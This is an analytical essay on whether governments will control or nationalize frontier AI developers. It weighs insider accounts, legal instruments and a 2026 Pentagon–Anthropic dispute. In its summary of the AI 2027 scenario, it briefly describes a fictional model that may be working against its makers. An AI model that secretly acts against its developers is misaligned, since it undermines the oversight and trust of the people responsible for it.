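# AI developers' expectations of government control and their effect on strategy

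## The insider accounts and the forms government control can take

For years, insiders at the companies that build the most capable AI models (the "developers"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have predicted that governments will want to control those models once officials understand how powerful they are. These insiders are current and former founders, executives, board members and employees. Many expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and they doubt that any state would leave it wholly in private hands. Some expect officials to ask to examine new models before release, while others expect something closer to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

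Expecting government control can change how an AI company guards its models, what it publishes and whom it sells to, even if no government ever acts. To judge this expectation, readers need some idea of how good the evidence is about what insiders have said. They also need to know what "control" means, since the word covers arrangements that have little in common.

### The developers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. They were partly motivated by rivalry with Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In May 2015 Altman had written to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He then asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start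 a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the state programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Three of the most important witnesses to OpenAI's early years, Dario Amodei, Sutskever and Musk, have gone on to run competitors. Amodei and a group of senior colleagues left around the end of 2020 after disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021. jhallard, a former employee of an AI developer, recalls in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the move looked economically irrational at the time. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

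### How good the record is

The largest single source is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people and also drew on correspondence and documents, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). About 90 of these people were current or former OpenAI insiders, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Altman did not give Hao an interview, according to NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025). Shortly before publication, he recommended the two books about him in which he had taken part. Hao told Big Think that there were only three books about him, so readers could infer that he meant them to skip hers.

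Hao writes as a critic. Her book argues that OpenAI resembles a colonial empire that uses a civilizing mission to excuse what it takes, and her selection of material probably favors that view. However, she first took insiders' talk of AI-made utopia or extinction for rhetoric, then concluded after meeting them that many sincerely believed it. That finding deserves extra weight because it complicates her case.

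The book also contained a large numerical error. In a correction, Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. The mistake understated residential water use in Cerrillos, a community near Santiago, by a factor of 1,000, which made the water use of a data centre that Google proposed to build there look far larger by comparison. In the correct units, the data centre could use slightly more water than the area's roughly 88,000 residents. The error does not affect what OpenAI staff told Hao, but it shows that the book's checks missed an implausible number that helped its argument. Hao accepted as fair the criticism that the figure had not been sense-checked.

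*The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) is a useful counterweight. This biography of Altman draws on more than two hundred interviews and was written with his cooperation. Cooperation gives a biographer access, but it also gives the subject some influence over the story. Hao and Hagey also relied largely on the same people, so agreement between their books is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent accounts would be.

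In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which they discussed in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also had internal memos, Slack messages and private notes. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* found no single decisive document among these, and the investigation's force comes from the accumulated evidence. Sutskever and Amodei wrote some of the memos, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both wrote while still at OpenAI, which makes the memos more credible, but both were building a case against Altman.

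The remaining evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the three-week trial in the spring of 2026 brought out hundreds of exhibits, including emails, diary entries and text messages. Witnesses including former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who had told the truth in 2015 or 2017.

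Musk and OpenAI, as opposing litigants, chose most of the documents that people quote, though the documents are genuine. OpenAI released emails of its own in March and December 2024. In *The truth Elon left out*, it accused Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's private journal and printed longer passages that favoured its own account. "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes as the work of two nonprofit watchdogs, gathers legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. It is useful for finding sources, but it doesn't independently corroborate the claims it repeats from them.

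Documents written at the time are the best evidence of what insiders privately expected. An email records what someone wrote before anyone knew how events would turn out, but it does not prove that the writer believed it. Altman's "Manhattan Project" message, for example, was a pitch to a very rich prospective backer.

Recollection by a named person ranks next, especially under oath, because others can challenge the speaker and consider their motives. Anonymous recollection is weaker and needs several witnesses who did not confer. Sutskever's much-quoted remark about a bunker became public through other people's recollections. Public statements rank last, although they are the easiest to verify, because an executive on a stage is also addressing investors, customers and officials. A forecast that governments will one day want to control the product is also a claim about how valuable the product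 is.

The record is also lopsided toward OpenAI, which has been the subject of books, a long magazine investigation and a trial. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had nothing comparable, and Safe Superintelligence has disclosed very little. Many of those who talked about OpenAI had fallen out with its leaders. People who leave in anger may remember accurately, and they are often the only ones free to speak, but they are not a fair sample of the staff. A pattern that appears only at OpenAI may be unique to the company, or it may reflect where reporters looked.

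### What counts as control

Ordinary regulation sets general rules for a whole class of companies and leaves each to run its business within them. A law requiring every developer to publish a safety plan is one example. Control begins when officials gain a say in particular decisions that management would otherwise make: whether a given model is released, when, to which customers and for what uses. Outright seizure is the most extreme form of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes regulation from control in much the same way, by custody, release authority, access and the final right to decide.

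A foreign government that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the model without gaining control of the developer. It needs no legal authority over the company. The developer keeps its own copy and still makes its own decisions, but it loses exclusive access to the technology. Insiders generally expect control from their home government, which has legal authority over them, and theft or coercion from foreign ones. The two fears are connected, because a government worried about theft has a reason to take charge of security.

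Seven forms of control run roughly from weakest to strongest.

**Voluntary review** means a developer shows officials a model before release and listens to their concerns. **Procurement conditions** are terms a government sets as a customer. **Licensing** legally requires a company to get permission before training or releasing certain models, much as drug makers need approval before selling a medicine. **State shareholding** means the government owns part of the company. **Compelled contracts** require the company to accept the government's orders and fill them first. In a **state-run project**, officials set the goal and fund and direct the work, with companies as contractors. **Ownership**, or nationalization, transfers the company to the state.

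| Form | Who decides | Who profits | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The company, after hearing officials | The company | Yes |
| Procurement conditions | Officials, over their own use of the product | The company | Yes, but it loses the sale and perhaps more |
| Licensing | An agency, over training or release | The company | Only by giving up the licensed activity |
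| State shareholding | Management, subject to the state's voting rights | All shareholders, including the state | Usually, if the state has to buy or negotiate for the shares |
| Compelled contracts | Officials, over what the company supplies and to whom first | The company | Only on grounds that the law allows |
| State-run project | Officials | Mainly the state; contractors earn a fee | Often, as a contractor, though under heavy pressure |
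| Ownership | The state | The state, which normally compensates the former owners | No, though owners can go to court |

The order is only approximate. When the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A strict licensing agency would have far more power over a developer than a shareholder on those terms. President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI developers in June 2026. The government's control would depend at least as much on the voting rights as on the size of the stake.

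The weakest forms of government control have a precedent in cryptography. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers on codes to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers were free to ignore it. A similar arrangement now exists for AI. The Cairo Review describes a US executive order of June 2026 that created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. It also relays reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access from them. Whether such a review is really voluntary depends on what happens to companies that decline, regardless of the order's wording.

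### The Defense Production Act and supply chain risk designations

Two US legal instruments come up constantly in arguments about compulsion, and commentators tend to credit both with more reach than they have.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. jhallard describes it as a tool for putting pressure on heavy industry, at first for steel and ships, later for aluminium and titanium, and more recently for strategic minerals and for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts judged necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production. Another provision lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used this last power, the mildest of the three, to make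 developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters.

The power to compel has limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. If the government orders a version of a model without its built-in refusals, the developer can answer that it does not supply that product. It can also argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms, a point no court has settled. Even for physical goods such as ventilators, jhallard notes, it is unclear whether the act covers products that a company does not yet make, and forced changes to a model's behaviour could also raise constitutional questions.

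The act also no longer permits seizure, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. President Truman tried to take over the steel mills in April 1952 without relying on that power, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure within two months.

Jhallard, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks these legal limits matter less than they seem to, because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. That may well be right over a decade. The steel case is a reason to doubt it over a few months, since Truman lost even during the Korean War.

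Under the main defense statute, a supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems where an adversary might sabotage or subvert the product. Officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. Lawmakers wrote the statute with hostile foreign suppliers in mind, so using it against Anthropic in the 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon stretched it considerably. The designation puts pressure on a developer through lost government work and through contractors who may drop the developer to protect their own government work. It does not force the developer to make anything or hand anything over, and the statute does not forbid private customers to buy from it.

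### The Manhattan Project

The usual precedent for the state-run end of the range is the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme to build an atomic bomb, which General Leslie Groves led from 1942. It cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The army chose the sites, controlled the information and decided what to build.

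The US government relied on outside institutions to carry out the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. Both institutions remained legally independent, but the government owned the plants and what they produced. After the war, Congress put the program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made nuclear information secret by default.

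The Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI because it started under different conditions. In 1942 the army had no atomic industry to displace and no paying customers to deprive of a product, and no stock market depended on the outcome. A government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI in 2026 would have to build it alongside, or out of, some of the most valuable companies in the world.

### The soft nationalization thesis

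The soft nationalization thesis is based on that difficulty. It appeared in 2024 as a reply to forecasts of a single government AI project, the best known of which was *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to the thesis, the US government will gain control in steps, through contracts, reporting rules, security requirements, limits on customers and perhaps board seats, while the companies stay in private hands. The government would take full ownership only as a last resort.

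Its proponents argue that American officials mostly credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and would fear losing that lead by ending the competition. The largest companies are also worth trillions of dollars, and their AI teams are so entangled with the rest of the business that the state could not easily separate them. The Cairo Review also lists legal fights over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the constitution. The most persuasive argument is that if officials can see the models early, secure them and use them for defense, they would gain little from ownership and take on a great deal of trouble.

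Jhallard, drawing on experience on the technical side of a developer, gives another reason. A developer depends on a small number of researchers, many of them already rich, who can leave for a competitor at will, whereas a steel mill still makes steel after a change of management. Money alone does not replace these researchers. Meta hired leading researchers away with enormous pay packages, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American developers. A government that forced its way in might end up with a company that was no longer at the frontier. The argument is strongest where the newest model matters, as in cyberwarfare. Jhallard concedes that an older, well-tested system will do for many military purposes, and in those cases a government would lose less by using coercion.

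China is a partial test of this reasoning, because its government has far more power over private companies and could presumably seize one. So far it has preferred what The Cairo Review calls state steering, through model registration, procurement, allocation of computing power and informal guidance. Beijing, too, may worry about losing the engineers, or it may already get what it wants without seizing a company.

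Proponents of the thesis expect the boundary between regulation and nationalization to blur. But if every reporting rule counts as a step towards nationalization, almost any future will confirm their prediction. The prediction is definite only when it is about whether a developer can still release a model, or withhold one, against the government's wishes.

The case against seizure also assumes that officials decide in advance how much control to take. The Cairo Review names four developments that could lead them to take more than they planned: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the technology, and a Chinese breakthrough. In Jhallard's invented scenario, financial trouble has the same effect, though nobody sets out to nationalize anything. Government pressure frightens a developer's investors, the developer can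 no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the state guarantees the debts to protect the wider economy, taking board seats in return.

Hao's preferred comparison, the British East India Company, ended this way. Parliament tightened its supervision of the company in 1773 and 1784, and ended the company's trading in 1833. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India from the company.

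## Why insiders expect governments to step in

In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would be a private venture. He told Musk that Y Combinator could probably recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", and the staff would earn something like start-up pay. Altman was describing what he wanted, not forecasting state control, and the only role he gave the state was regulation, which he said the new organization would "aggressively support". The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the correspondence that the lawsuit and OpenAI made public.

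In their New Yorker investigation, Farrow and Marantz attribute a much more direct statement to Altman. They report that he also warned that AI might one day threaten national security so gravely that Washington would be forced to take over OpenAI, perhaps by nationalizing it and moving its work to a protected desert bunker. The reporters paraphrase him without quoting an email or memo. They give no date, though they place the warning in their account of 2015, before Musk agreed to fund the project. If that timing is right, Altman foresaw nationalization before OpenAI existed. If he said it years later, looking back, it is much weaker evidence, because by then other people had made the idea familiar. In either case, the warning was conditional. The bunker he described would house a company under state control, and it has no evident connection with the shelter that Sutskever later mentioned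 to colleagues.

### Aschenbrenner's dated forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading developers would merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

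Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI developers might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also included cloud companies. His forecast therefore does not require the state to buy or seize anything. The companies would join "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks. The government would keep military uses to itself, while companies could later sell civilian versions, much as Boeing drew on its bomber work for the 707 airliner. He pointed out that private contractors may make components of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so private companies would have an unusually large role in his project for a weapon of mass destruction.

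Aschenbrenner's chapter is best read as both a forecast of a government project and a reluctant wish for one, although he described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He calls such a project the only sane option available and argues that if it is coming anyway, it had better come early. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the chapter as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Dubach is right that Aschenbrenner was advocating a government project, but calling it nationalization on that scale goes too far, given the joint venture he had in mind.

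### Amodei's essays and "AI 2027"

Dario Amodei has written at length about the state's role without making a comparable forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful systems quickly and delay their adversaries' access to them. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries willing to join. Under this proposal, private companies could continue to build the systems.

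In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies, one of which he runs. He wanted democracies to use AI for defense and to rule out using it for mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. These positions concern how AI is used and leave open who should own the companies that develop it.

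"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, describes state control of AI month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, China brings its AI researchers together in a single state-backed effort in 2026, then steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. The US president receives a memo with options that run up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalizing OpenBrain, the fictional American developer, would ruin what makes it productive. The president settles for tougher security terms in OpenBrain's defense contract, and military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team.

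In the scenario AI 2027, government officials get a real say in decisions only in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. A joint committee of officials and company leaders then oversees the project. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the rival developers' computing power to OpenBrain. AI 2027 forecasts these events without recommending them, and it is also a warning, since the other ending is human extinction.

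Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" both predict that Chinese espionage will push the US government to act, but they differ on when and how far. Aschenbrenner expects officials to set up a national project before superintelligence arrives. In "AI 2027", officials react late and end up sharing control with a company that knows far more than they do.

### Altman and Mulligan in 2026

By early 2026, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in their contract dispute, making government control a practical question. Around the start of March, Altman took questions on X about OpenAI's own Pentagon contract. According to SoylentNews, he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not look "super likely on the current trajectory". He favored a close partnership between governments and developers,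 and said he had sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions.

Altman tentatively wished for a government project but said one was unlikely. It is hard to judge how strong the wish was, both because an executive risks little by praising a project he considers unlikely and because of the setting. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) presents the session as an attempt to win favor for his work with the Pentagon, although he also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

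In the same session, a developer from Missouri asked whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, answered "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy." Some reports call her Katherine, but Fortune (2026) gives her name as Katrina. SoylentNews and Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* appear to have taken the exchange from The New Stack, so they do not corroborate each other.

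Mulligan was asked about contracts, and her answer applies only to them. The part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the department use its technology "for all lawful purposes" and refers to existing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune reports that OpenAI also said it would build classifiers to refuse prompts that crossed its red lines. The contract and the classifiers apply to models that OpenAI has agreed to supply. If officials wanted a model that OpenAI had withheld, they would turn to a statute, and a contract cannot stop Congress from passing a new law.

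### Karp and Sacks blame the developers' rhetoric

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, thinks the developers are bringing nationalization on themselves. At a technology summit in March 2026, he argued that Silicon Valley could not announce the end of white-collar work, snub the military and expect to keep its technology. Musk replied "Good point" on social media, according to Futurism. In June, Karp said he had been telling the heads of large technology companies for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He especially criticized companies that credit AI for layoffs they made for other reasons.

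David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge that week. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats. Sacks blamed the proposal's popularity on Altman's and Amodei's predictions of massive job losses. He wrote that he could "almost support" the bill "as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). But he opposed nationalization, which he thought would let the state monitor Americans and rewrite history.

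Both men have an interest in making this charge. Palantir benefits when technology companies feel obliged to work with the Pentagon, and Sacks was defending the light regulation he had promoted in office. Their charge is still plausible. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman used Anthropic's own language in this way in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Anthropic had proposed a threshold for blocking a model's release, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Ackerman (2026) presented it as permission to harm up to 50, which is a poor reading of a safety threshold.

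It is harder to show that rhetoric, rather than the job market, produced the demand for public ownership. Lichtenberg reports more than 142,000 technology layoffs in the first months of 2026, and a fall of about 20 percent since 2024 in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25. People who lose their jobs can be angry without any prompting from executives. It is also unclear how AI developers should respond to the charge. If they believe their own predictions, keeping quiet would mean hiding a serious risk from the public to protect their ownership.

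Karp and Sacks describe a different route to state control than Aschenbrenner does. Public anger over jobs and wealth could produce a law like Sanders's even if AI gave no country a military advantage.

### Expecting control and wanting it

Whether governments will control AGI is a separate question from whether they should, though people often hear a forecast of state control as a request for it or a complaint. The record contains nearly every combination of answers. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a post from March 2025, separates the two questions explicitly. It says that governments will probably try to take control, but that it is unclear whether this would be good. Fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for accident or misuse, while state control could concentrate power and speed up a race with China.

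People can also want public ownership without believing in AGI. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for public AI developers on grounds of openness and democratic oversight, and dismisses the goal of replacing humans with AGI as fanciful.

| Speaker | Expects state control? | Wants it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, by 2027 or 2028 | Yes, reluctantly |
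| Author of the March 2025 post | Probably, though perhaps too late | Undecided |
| Altman, March 2026 | Not on the current trajectory | Perhaps |
| Karp, 2026 | Yes, unless companies change course | No |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Sees companies and government already merging | No |
| Schneier on Security, August 2026 | Makes no forecast | Yes, if investors abandon the companies |

The distinction affects how much weight each forecast deserves. Someone who wants a government project has a reason to call it inevitable, since that makes opposition look pointless, while someone who dreads it has a reason to exaggerate the danger so that colleagues take it seriously. Altman's remark fits neither pattern, but he had a contract to defend.

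### The argument and its first premise

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument behind the expectation, and most other insiders use parts of it. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever holds it a decisive military or intelligence advantage.
2. Governments will recognize this in time to act.
3. Private companies can neither secure such a system nor hold it legitimately.
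4. Governments have the means to take control.

Therefore, the argument concludes, governments will take control.

Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He has in mind superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before the country could use them.

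The best objection is that an army with a better model would still have to build drones, train its units and learn when to trust the model's output. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies change the world only as fast as institutions can adopt them, which usually takes decades. Aschenbrenner expects AI workers to shorten this process to a few years, but that is a separate forecast and needs its own evidence.

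Hacking is the exception, because it needs little new hardware. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out cyberattacks as well as elite state-sponsored groups. That ability is well short of a decisive advantage, but no intelligence agency could ignore it.

The argument that governments will step in also works with a weaker premise, that officials come to believe a rival might gain a decisive advantage. Officials act on their fears, which may be wrong. The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared a German one, which Germany was nowhere near completing.

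### Will officials notice in time?

Aschenbrenner expects officials to be late and clumsy, as they were with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the American committee ignored its report for months before a full-scale effort began that December. His other example is the COVID-19 pandemic. American officials dismissed the danger until early March 2020, and within weeks Congress had appropriated money equal to more than a tenth of the country's annual output.

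The least secure part of the premise is that the government will act in time. In both of Aschenbrenner's examples, it could start late and still have enough time. The first atomic test came three and a half years after the full-scale effort began. If AI systems start doing most AI research themselves, the period between unmistakable evidence and superintelligence could be much shorter. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and he leaves open whether officials will understand a couple of years ahead or only in the middle of the acceleration.

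The March 2025 post offers a partial reply. Its author expects national-security staff to understand the issue before elected politicians do, and thinks they could begin without a formal decision. A couple of officials might visit each developer and ask to follow its progress, adding that nobody wants the circus of involving Congress. Such monitoring takes few resources and could expand as the evidence grew. The author admits to having no special knowledge of government, and reports that many people who work on AI safety are certain officials will act in time, while many others are equally certain they won't.

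By the summer of 2026 American politicians were paying attention to AI, though not always to the military stakes that, according to the argument, will move them to act. When Trump told reporters in June about a possible partnership with the AI companies, he talked about letting the public share in the profits. Ma quotes him as saying that if people benefited, "they're going to like it better".

### Can companies secure it, and may they hold it?

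For the third premise, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can protect a superintelligence from a determined Chinese effort to steal it, and that this alone would justify a government project. Defense contractors guard secret designs under government rules and remain privately owned. An AI developer could do the same, but the rules Aschenbrenner has in mind are so severe that its managers would have little freedom left. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work inside secure government-approved facilities and have less freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centers.

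On legitimacy, Aschenbrenner argues that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He compares leaving such a person in charge to giving Musk command of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the governance structures developers designed to restrain their executives collapsed the first time anyone tested them, an apparent reference to the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman.

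In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an arrangement that would weaken this premise. He suggests that private corporations could develop AGI if investors around the world held their shares, their internal governance were stronger, and a government set the framework for responsible development. One of his stated aims is to reduce the risk of expropriation.

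Altman has pursued a simpler version, a government stake in AI companies. He first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to Ma, and Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that by July 2026 he was suggesting 5 percent. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a small non-voting stake could give developers political cover, because they could say that citizens share the gains. The returns might pay for retraining workers or public computing power.

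A small stake would address the complaint that a few people will get all the money, but not the complaint that they will give all the orders. Sanders's bill is meant to address the second complaint, which is one reason the companies have much more to fear from it than from Altman's proposal.

A deeper objection is that governments may be no safer. Aschenbrenner relies on constitutions, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders, institutions that he says have held for centuries. Much of that protection exists because governments need many people to cooperate, and fewer people could refuse if machines did the work of soldiers and analysts. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI tools that need only a few operators could get around these safeguards.

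The claim about legitimacy is also a value judgment in a supposedly descriptive argument. It helps predict events only if officials share it. There is good reason to think many do, including officials who would never accept Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence, because few defense ministries are comfortable letting a supplier decide how they may use a weapon.

### Does the state have the means?

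The March 2025 post claims that existing US law is probably sufficient for the government to take control of AGI if courts take its potential seriously. The support for this is thin, because the post's author has no legal training and relied on summaries from two chatbots. One chatbot gave the Atomic Energy Act as an example of controlling a technology before specific weapons existed, but Congress passed that act in 1946, the year after the US dropped atomic bombs on Japan.

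Export law is better evidence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration withdrew it that May, so it was never tested in court, but government lawyers evidently thought they had the authority. Still, the power to stop weights from leaving the country is much narrower than the power to run the company that made them. The Defense Production Act has the limits already described, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Congress could fill gaps in the statutes, but it could not remove the duty to compensate, and taking over companies of this size would cost the government an enormous amount.

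Talent is the more serious obstacle to coercion. Jhallard imagines a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon to show how it might fail without open rebellion. In this scenario, the government forces the company to retrain a model to remove its refusals, and the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four key researchers leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety staff. Later, classified work divides employees by who has a clearance. Jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026, so even a modest slowdown would significantly reduce it.

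Aschenbrenner has two replies. He expects many researchers to regard joining a national project as a duty, and he ends the chapter by telling his friends he will see them "in the desert", an allusion to Los Alamos. That appeal worked in 1943, during a world war against Nazi Germany, but it might fail with employees who joined a company because they distrusted concentrated power. He also argues, though only in a footnote about coups, that AI will have automated most of the staff's work by the time of superintelligence. If so, the government would lose less when people left, but it would then be intervening at the last moment, which Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous time.

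Competition between developers can make government control harder or easier. If the state takes over one company and slows it down, the best researchers and customers can move to a rival. Aschenbrenner's solution is to merge all the leading developers, which would end the competition that many officials credit for the American lead. Jhallard describes a less drastic method, in which officials could steer chip deliveries, grid connections and building permits toward cooperative companies. Competition then helps the government, because a company that refuses a request knows that a competitor may accept it. OpenAI concluded its Pentagon agreement just as the government was blacklisting Anthropic.

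### From "can" to "will"

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fifth, that the gradual methods of soft nationalization will not be enough. Aschenbrenner argues for it by saying that regulation is too slow for a crisis in which the facts change every week. This is reasonable for an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, but much less persuasive for the years before one.

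The four premises also all have to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all are true at only 41 percent. But they are not really independent, because a single frightening event, such as an AI-run attack on a power grid, would convince officials of the danger, discredit the companies and persuade Congress to grant new powers, all in the same month. People who forecast state control are therefore largely forecasting that such an event will happen before the technology is beyond anyone's control.

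The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major revolution in information technology has brought calls for sweeping political control. Those calls usually failed in the United States. An important exception came during the First World War, when the navy took over most of the country's radio stations and, in 1918, President Wilson put the telephone and telegraph networks under the Post Office. The government returned the networks to the companies by the following summer.

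According to the March 2025 post, governments later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to contain cryptography. Anyone with an AI model's files can copy it, as with cryptography, but the most advanced models need huge, visible and expensive facilities, as nuclear weapons do. A government therefore has its best opportunity to take control while a model is in training, before copies of the weights have spread.

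## What governments have done so far

By early December 2026, no government had nationalized a leading AI developer. In the previous ten months, however, American officials had threatened Anthropic with compulsion, blacklisted it as a security risk and forced its two best models offline for nearly three weeks. These actions may have as much to do with the company's relations with one administration as with AI, but they are still the best available evidence of what officials do when a government and a developer disagree.

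### The Pentagon's demand

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers used a special version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

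In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei spent the winter trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, which left little to negotiate.

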